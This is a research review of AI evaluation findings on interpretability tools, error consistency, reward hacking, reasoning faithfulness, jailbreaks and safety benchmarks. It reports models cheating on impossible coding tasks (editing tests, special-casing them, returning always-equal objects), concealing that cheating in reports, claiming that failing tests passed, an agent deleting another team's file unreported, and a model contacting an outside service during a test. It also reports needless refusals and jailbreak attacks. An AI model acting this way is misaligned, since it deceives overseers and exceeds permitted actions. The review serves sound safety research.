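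No tool improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predicting agents and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools sometimes helped. In the coding case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. But elsewhere the tools' output left out the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually mentioned both the behavior and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected the two.

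The test may understate how useful the tools are. All three had helped in earlier exercises where researchers looked for behavior deliberately trained into a model. Most behaviors in the new test were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the cause was often visible in the text. Anthropic mostly uses such tools for more complicated behavior, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result discouraging, since simple behavior with a checkable cause should be easier for the tools. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

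### Do the tools fail on the same inputs?

None of these experiments measured whether different kinds of tools fail on the same inputs. Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders with other autoencoders, and Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on different models. Karvonen and colleagues came closest by giving three tools the same kind of question, but they compared the tools' overall performance rather than which questions each one got wrong.

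There is reason to expect attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders to fail on some of the same inputs, because both rely on learned features. When the features reconstruct a prompt badly, more of the attribution graph will consist of error nodes. Rare concepts may be a problem for both tools.

Probes are less likely to share these failures because they use the whole activation, including the part an autoencoder leaves out. If an autoencoder lacks a feature for a borough, a probe trained on that borough might still detect it. A linear formula can, by definition, predict linear error from the activation, and most probes are linear formulas. However, someone must decide what a probe should look for and supply labeled examples.

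It is also unclear how much the inputs that are hard for a tool overlap with those that are hard for the model. Engels and colleagues tested whether the model's loss on a token predicted the size of the autoencoder's error, and found that it was a much worse predictor than the full activation. The loss is one number while the activation is thousands, so the comparison is uneven and does not rule out a substantial overlap.

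A direct test would apply all the tools to the same prompts and record each tool's failures alongside the model's. The scores would need a common unit, since autoencoder error is measured per token, a probe's mistakes per claim and a graph's success per prompt. Researchers would also need to train each tool with several random seeds, because a low overlap between an autoencoder's failures and a probe's could mean only that each tool fails on different prompts every time it is retrained.

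## How models behave on tasks they find hard

Models make more errors on harder tasks, and they may also make different kinds of errors. One model may give the same wrong answer every time, another may give a different wrong answer each time, and a third may cheat to appear successful. These failures need different remedies. For example, voting over many attempts can correct scattered errors but not an error the model repeats.

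### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of very capable models will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like industrial accidents. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers calculated the incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. They kept the model fixed and collected at least 30 answers per question. The answers varied because the model samples its words at random and, on some tests, because the example questions in the prompt changed.

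The example below has two invented models and ten questions with four options each. It uses squared distance, one of the paper's measures, and counts the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0. A wrong answer has an error of 2 because it differs from the correct answer on two options.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Always right on seven questions, always picks the same wrong option on the other three | Right 70% of the time on every question, picks each wrong option 10% of the time |
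| Error | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bias² | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 80% |

Suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time. Model A always fails the same 30% of questions, while model B has a 30% chance of failing any question on each attempt. A majority vote over many attempts would correct all of model B's errors and none of model A's. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with OpenAI's o4-mini on graduate-level science questions, where averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

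### Reasoning length

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer on average. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

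Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the answers to each question into two halves, one with shorter reasoning and one with longer. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

However, raising the amount of reasoning through the developers' settings slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't seem to cause inconsistent errors by itself. Uncertainty may instead cause a model both to reason longer and to answer less consistently.

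Faulty answer keys are also unlikely to explain the pattern. They are concentrated among the hardest questions, but a capable model is marked wrong every time it answers a question with a faulty key, so they would make errors on the hardest questions look more consistent, not less.

Small early mistakes may partly explain why a model's answers to a hard problem vary between attempts. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempts at competition math. Errors often appeared early and then spread through steps that each made sense given the one before. If the early mistake differs between attempts, the final answer will too.

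### Model size

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, grouping general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest of these questions.

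A model can become more incoherent even as its total error falls. If a larger model reduces bias² from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, its total error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but its incoherence rises from 33% to 50%. Qwen3 models showed this pattern on the hardest questions. Bias fell with model size about as fast as on easier questions, but variance fell much more slowly.

Reasoning length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) concludes that Qwen3's reasoning length is largely a matter of style and depends little on how easily the model reaches the answer. But in Hägele and colleagues' data, Qwen3 was less accurate on questions where it reasoned longer, so length was at least somewhat related to difficulty.

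### What incoherence implies for safety

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are likely to be inconsistent and less likely to reflect a stable wrong goal. RobertM disputes this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that is right 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options would score as 97% incoherent on the squared-distance measure, although few people would call it incoherent. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

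Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this criticism in replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the paper studies only whether errors are consistent across attempts. Another apologized for a hastily written blog post about the paper and revised it. The post now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. The researchers still defend their finding on reasoning length, which they consider their most robust.

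One of the replies also argues that incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the paper's three main settings. In one, small networks learned to imitate an optimization procedure. The other was a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence or coherence. Neither setting involved language models answering questions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding on reasoning length. A long argument may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one does. If so, the comparison within each question reflects the questions rather than the models. The correlation still holds under this objection, but its cause is less certain.

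Even if hard tasks produce inconsistent errors, those errors can be harmful. If an agent deletes a company's records in only one run out of a hundred, the company still loses its records. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over attempts is often impractical for agents, because many actions can't be undone.

A consistent error also doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal. Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested misread which object had got full of ink, choosing the pen rather than the coffee. RobertM similarly argues that the small networks' consistent errors came from a lack of ability.

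Another objection in the post is that the paper assumes models don't deliberately deceive. One of the researchers replied that deception would show up as bias, because the model would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the test brings out the deception. A model that answers every quiz question correctly and misbehaves only elsewhere would show neither bias nor variance on the quiz.

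### Tasks that no one can do honestly

Hägele and colleagues say their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Researchers can measure it by giving models tasks that can't be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. A single test expects a wrong result in the one-off version, while two tests contradict each other in the conflicting version.

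The standard instructions forbade changing the tests and told the model to stop and explain any flaw it found, so a model could pass only by cheating. Some models edited the tests anyway, while others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected result. In a more elaborate trick, the model's code returned an object that counted as equal to anything.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Letting models end the task by asking for human help reduced the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Opus 4.1.

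Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome, and gave each one five tests, one of which contradicted the description. They told the agents to follow the description and not to edit the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

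| Model | Attempts in which it cheated | Cheating attempts in which its report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

These tasks were impossible but not difficult, since any of the models could have written a correct palindrome checker. The models cheated because their instructions conflicted. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the description takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts.

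The conflicting instructions may excuse some of the cheating, but they don't excuse hiding it. The models' reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the cheating attempts, but their reports explained it clearly in only 30%. In about a third of these attempts, the reasoning described the model's own solution as a hack or cheating.

A single sentence can also increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), about 7% of agents running one OpenAI model and working alone cheated on programming problems with a faulty test. Adding a sentence that said code passing the visible tests is accepted raised the share to 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts, even after it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

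A model that rarely cheats in one experiment may cheat more often in another. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and found that Sonnet 5.5, which had never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, cheated on 21.7% of them, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All of the cheating was on one-off tasks, where code can single out the faulty test, and no model passed a conflicting task.

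The measured rate of deception also depends on how deception is defined. On an impossible coding task described in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the rate fell from 57% to 2.1% when the evaluators adopted a stricter definition.

### Tasks that are hard but solvable

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied real software problems with known fixes and found that models rarely tried to obtain the fix on easy problems and did so mostly on the hardest ones. Models usually tried honestly first. When they got stuck, many searched the project's history for the later version containing the fix, and some then searched the rest of the computer. Because these problems were solvable, the results provide evidence about the effect of difficulty alone, which cheating on impossible tasks does not.

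Nearly every model Gui tested did this, but the main experiment covered only 20 tasks, chosen to be challenging, with three runs per model. The definition of cheating was also broad. Listing the computer's installed software libraries could count as the most serious kind of cheating, although a programmer might have an honest reason to do it.

Other experiments suggest that repeated failure makes cheating somewhat more likely. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's original experiment, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. But Ozer and Nti made that comparison after seeing the results. Their planned test, which combined the two kinds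 of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this inside the model. They had models write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going well or badly. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gives a direction, and researchers can measure how far the model's activations point along it at any moment.

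In the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B cheated on impossible SWE-bench tasks, the measure rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size. It barely rose in runs where the model didn't cheat. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction from the activations cut cheating from 97% to 39%. Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating, but the model then often reported that failing tests had passed.

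The measure reached the level typical of cheating at some point in 73% of the runs without cheating, so reaching that level did not mean the model would cheat. The researchers then tried programming problems that could be solved honestly but came with a function that returned the answer, which the model was not supposed to use. The measure again rose before Qwen cheated, but Qwen cheated in only five runs. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was about as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated. The evidence that a sense of failure drives cheating therefore comes mainly from one model on impossible tasks.

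In Ghosh's study, by contrast, half of the 55 cheats in the main analysis happened by the agent's fourth turn, and in 16 cases the agent wrote the cheat before running any test. The number of failed tests in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. These agents could read the faulty test at the start and see what it required, so they did not need to fail first to find out.

Whether models cheat may depend more on opportunity than on difficulty. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. The cheating rate was 82.5% on a task where the training and test data overlapped, but only 16.3% on a classification task with no signal to learn, where one might expect the most cheating.

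Cheating also makes it harder to tell which tasks a model can do. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the research organization METR tried to estimate the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the model could reliably complete. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating, and METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

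### Whether written reasoning can be trusted on hard tasks

A developer could catch some of this cheating by reading the model's written reasoning, but only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. An early test put a hint in the prompt and checked whether a model that used it said so. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time, as cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026).

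Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on the written steps. They took correct solutions, changed one step (for example, by replacing a 2 with a 7), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, it had not relied on that step as written. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Continuations that led to a wrong answer |
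|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the planted errors were numerical in the math problems and verbal in the other two sets. But when the researchers planted numerical errors in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the continuations went wrong. A Llama model showed the same pattern, and a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning showed a weaker one, following fewer of the planted errors.

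On this evidence, the written steps matter more on harder questions. However, a model may follow a planted error because it can't detect the error. Jia and Mu therefore distinguish their measure from full faithfulness, which would require the text to describe the model's internal computation.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy general-knowledge questions, a probe could often read the final answer from the activations long before the written reasoning revealed it, so the rest of the reasoning was largely for show. On difficult science questions, the model seemed to work out the answer as it wrote. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions but only up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

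*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks of varying difficulty. On two easy tasks, classifying sentiment and solving grade-school math problems, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for most general-purpose models. For Grok-4's reasoning mode, the share reached 48% on medical questions. But some models trained for reasoning depended on their written steps even on the easy tasks, so this dependence varies with training as well as difficulty.

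These results are consistent with the earlier finding about hints. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem and still fail to mention that a hint influenced its answer. On hard tasks, the written steps are more likely to include some of the reasoning the model used, but they may still leave some out.

A model's final report to the user can leave out even more than its reasoning does. But in Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 disclosed their cheating only in the final report. They did not mention it in any of 52 cases while they worked, then disclosed it every time Ghosh asked for a final report on what they had changed and why.

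## Whether safety failures fall on the most resistant inputs

If the inputs that every model and analysis tool fails on were also the ones that led models to behave unsafely, developers would have the least insight into the failures that matter most, but they would know where to look for them. If the two sets of inputs are unrelated, developers have to look for unsafe behavior everywhere.

### The overlap test

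A direct test would take a large, representative set of inputs and give each one three labels: whether every model in a group fails on it, whether every analysis tool fails on it, and whether a model behaves unsafely on it. Inputs with both of the first two labels are the resistant ones. Researchers could then compare the number of inputs that are both resistant and unsafe with the number expected by chance:

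expected overlap = (resistant inputs × unsafe inputs) / all inputs

Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts are resistant and 100 produce unsafe behavior. We would expect 5 prompts to be in both groups by chance, but in the table 15 prompts are in both.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| Not resistant | 85 | 9,415 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

An overlap of 15 is three times the chance level, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. But a developer who checked only the resistant prompts, which are 5% of all prompts, would miss 85% of the unsafe ones. The threefold estimate is also imprecise because there are only 100 unsafe prompts, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 times chance.

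The calculation has to treat resistance to both models and tools as one label. Suppose that, out of 10,000 prompts, 1,000 defeat every model, 1,000 defeat every tool, and 100 produce safety failures. If these three labels were unrelated, one prompt would have all of them, so an overlap of 15 would look like fifteen times chance. But suppose 500 prompts defeat both models and tools, when chance would give 100. A factor of five then comes from the overlap between models and tools, which has nothing to do with safety.

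Some other property of the prompts could also produce the overlap. The next table has the same totals as the first but splits the prompts by length.

| | Prompts | Resistant | Unsafe | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 16 |
| Short | 8,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |

Even if resistance and unsafe behavior were unrelated among long prompts and among short ones, the expected overlap would be about 16. Length alone could therefore explain the observed overlap of 15. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare prompts of similar length, and ideally of similar topic and style.

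Each of the studies that come closest to this test applied only one or two of the three labels to its inputs.

### Deciding what counts as unsafe

Graders often disagree about whether a response is harmful, whereas a math answer is usually right or wrong. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the effect of this disagreement. They collected one response from each of thirteen open models to every prompt in five benchmarks of harmful requests, then scored the same responses with each of five scoring methods.

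The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method rated 97% of responses to its prompts unsafe. The other four methods rated between about 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. Across the benchmarks, changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9). This difference is only suggestive because so few models were tested.

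The choice of scoring method limits what an overlap test can find. If 97% of all responses count as unsafe, resistant prompts can be at most 1.03 times as likely as the average prompt to produce an unsafe response. If 12% do, they can be up to eight times as likely. The scoring methods disagreed most in gray areas, such as questions about how data breaches expose private information, where one method counts any real explanation as unsafe and another counts only practical instructions. Such prompts resemble the ambiguous questions in other benchmarks, and a broad scoring method could make every model appear to fail on them.

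"Unsafe" also covers several kinds of behavior. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzed up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors behind the results of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they could not clearly determine whether there were two factors or three.

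Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Refusing the harmful requests had a correlation of between −0.67 and −0.77 with answering the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would have no failures on the harmful requests but would fail on all the harmless ones. Which prompts count as safety failures therefore depends on which behavior the benchmark measures.

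Some tests count a correct answer as unsafe. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) included a set of biology questions scored this way because they test knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The questions that every model gets wrong therefore show no unsafe behavior.

A safe label can also be wrong if a model behaves better because it knows it is being tested. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* simulated this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. A check for improbable patterns of answers detected at least 80% of the runs with selective caution, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 35% of the runs with uniform caution. Adding a comparison with the model's past results raised detection to 94–97%.

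### Jailbreaks and a sparse autoencoder

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used jailbreaks to compare unsafe behavior with the output of an analysis tool called a sparse autoencoder. They gave 9,938 jailbreaks to Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model graded the responses and judged 4,571 of the jailbreaks (46%) successful. They then applied the autoencoder, which had 65,536 features, to Llama's activations for the last token of each prompt, just before the answer began.

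Their main result is that, of 100 of those features, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. But the researchers picked these 100 because they were the features most correlated with success, so successful jailbreaks were bound to activate more of them.

The gap is probably too large to come from selection alone. By a rough calculation, picking the best 100 from 65,536 features with no real link to success would produce a gap of about two features, whereas the observed gap is five. The chosen features therefore seem to carry some information about which jailbreaks succeed, but they could just represent topics or writing styles that the model refuses less often.

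Counting every active feature avoids the selection problem. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features by this count, but the paper shows the difference only in a chart and does not give its size. A simple classifier that used only the number of additional active features labeled 67.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always predicting that a jailbreak will fail. It isn't clear whether the classifier counted all features or the chosen 100. With 67.8% accuracy, it would flag about 48% of the prompts and catch 67% of the successful ones, 1.4 times as many as flagging the same number of prompts at random.

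An autoencoder may use many features for a prompt and still reproduce its activations well, so a high feature count does not mean that the tool has failed. Suresh and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to increase the number of active features, the reconstruction error or both, but they report only the number of features for the jailbreaks. Their result links unsafe behavior to prompts that activate more features, in one model and with one tool.

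The researchers also trained the model to move its features on successful jailbreaks toward the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, and it did not refuse more harmless requests. This is a useful defense, but it doesn't show that the extra features caused the unsafe answers. The model had refused the unsuccessful jailbreaks, so the training pushed its activations toward the state that precedes a refusal. That would make it comply less often, whatever the extra features represent.

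### Unusual, long and selected prompts

Suresh and colleagues attribute their results to distribution shift, meaning that an input differs from the training data. Distribution shift could plausibly make all three kinds of failure occur on the same inputs, because a strange prompt may be unlike the text from which the model learned its general abilities, the examples that taught it to refuse, and the text used to train the autoencoder.

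They tested the idea by adding typos to multiple-choice questions. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama. The effect was weaker on a version of the test designed to exclude questions the models might have seen in training. There, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and increased its active features by about 10%.

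The same change therefore made questions harder for the model and more complicated for the tool. However, these figures are averages over many questions, so they do not show whether the questions with the most extra features were the ones Llama got wrong.

It is also difficult to tell which inputs are unusual. Using a small model trained only on children's stories, the researchers combined reconstruction error and feature activity into one score and compared it with two standard measures, one based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions and the other on how far its activations lie from typical ones. When 20% of the words contained typos, the three measures hardly agreed on which texts were most unusual, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.09. When 80% of the words contained typos, the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.66.

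Prompt length is a simpler explanation for the jailbreak result, and the experiment did not control for it. Many jailbreaks place the request inside a long fictional scene. If longer prompts leave more features active at the last token and also succeed more often, the number of active features will predict success even if it has no connection with compliance. Comparing successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks of similar length and style would help settle this.

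Collections of jailbreaks also don't represent normal use, because attackers keep the prompts that work. Developers train models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, so attackers turn to stranger ones. As a result, unsafe behavior in these collections will seem concentrated on strange inputs, even if the same model also behaves unsafely on ordinary prompts that no attacker has tried. To estimate how much safety failures and resistant inputs overlap in normal use, researchers need inputs collected without regard to how models respond to them.

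### Safety failures that models share

The jailbreak experiment used one model, so it cannot show whether other models fail on the same prompts. Large benchmark studies include many models but tend to discard the most relevant items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed every item on which all models behaved alike, because such items don't help distinguish between models. Removing these and the unanswered items reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067. The 188 removed items, which the analysis does not cover, may include some on which every model behaved unsafely and some that every model handled safely.

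Any prompt that gets an unsafe response from every model must be among the safest model's failures, so that model's score limits how many such prompts there can be. Spagliardi and colleagues tested 77 models on 1,000 prompts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful responses. Of these models, 67 responded safely more than 95% of the time. The safest did so 99.9% of the time, so at most about one of the 1,000 prompts could have gotten an unsafe response from all 77. The prompts date from 2022, and newer attacks may work on more models.

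Spagliardi and colleagues also estimated how difficult each prompt was to answer safely. They warn that these estimates are specific to the models tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts.

Some attacks that make one AI model misbehave also work on others. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked agents from ten leading developers. Attackers succeeded against every agent, and about 4% of conversations led to a rule violation. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. That is well above 4%, although the 4% figure includes many weak attempts. Models therefore share some of these weaknesses, but at least half of the attacks did not transfer.

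### Hard examples in safety training and research

Difficulty could also affect safety indirectly, by making safety training or research less effective. When Gao and colleagues trained models to favor the better of two responses, including the most difficult examples lowered the models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%, although larger models could learn from more of these examples than smaller ones could.

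Wrong labels do not seem to be the main reason for the drop in performance. The drop remained when the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of examples. It should have shrunk if most of those labels had been wrong. A minority of wrong labels could still have contributed, because reversing every label also makes the correct ones wrong, and the drop was larger on a dataset known to contain mislabeled examples. The win rate measures how good the answers seem to an automated judge, not how safe they are, so difficult examples can weaken this kind of training without making the model behave unsafely.

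Judging safety research is another hard task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, it estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at agent tasks.

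On this evidence, general progress in AI has not made these judgments easy. But each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it.

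The labels are opinions, and researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap between the two proposals' scores. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web.

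A model's mistakes in judging proposals would matter for safety if developers relied on it to decide which research to pursue, though the mistakes aren't unsafe behavior in themselves.

### The same scenarios, different models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows that models behave differently on the same inputs, so unsafe behavior does not come mainly from the inputs. One of its tests measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

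GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developer alone does not explain the range, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. The scenarios were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models and how their developers trained them. Astra's low rate shows that cheating is avoidable in these scenarios.

The averages do not show whether the remaining failures fall on the same scenarios. Astra's 0.8% average could come entirely from one scenario in which it cheats 20% of the time. If other models also cheat most in that scenario, relative persistence would be strong even though Astra had almost stopped cheating. Testing this would require each model's rate in each scenario and a separate measure of how hard the scenarios are.

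Models differed less in a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on hacking exercises and that most would not admit it when asked. 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, based on 475 runs per model. The range might have been wider with models from other developers, since all five came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test.

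In one of the institute's runs, the model behaved unsafely on a task that a faulty setup had made unsolvable. It kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. A single case cannot show whether cheating is more common on impossible tasks.

### Unwanted behavior on easy prompts

Models also misbehave on inputs that are neither difficult nor obviously strange. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found many such failures with an automated search. One language model writes prompts with various characteristics, another grades the target model's responses, and the search concentrates on the characteristics that produced the worst responses.

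Some of the failures are relevant to safety. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Others were needless refusals, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

Murray and colleagues ran a separate search for each model and type of failure, and each search ended with 75 prompts. In the searches for needless refusals, all 75 prompts caused one for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Opus 4.5. These figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the searches keep the prompts that cause failures. But when the researchers reworded the top prompts from nine of the searches in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to each version, the models still failed in tens of percent of the responses for most of these searches.

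The researchers traced several failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public, to patterns its developers had not intended to teach. For example, if a phrasing appears in training mostly alongside corrections of false statements, a model may start correcting true statements phrased that way too. This is almost the reverse of distribution shift, because the prompt fails when it resembles training examples that called for a different response. A search limited to difficult or unusual inputs could easily miss such prompts.
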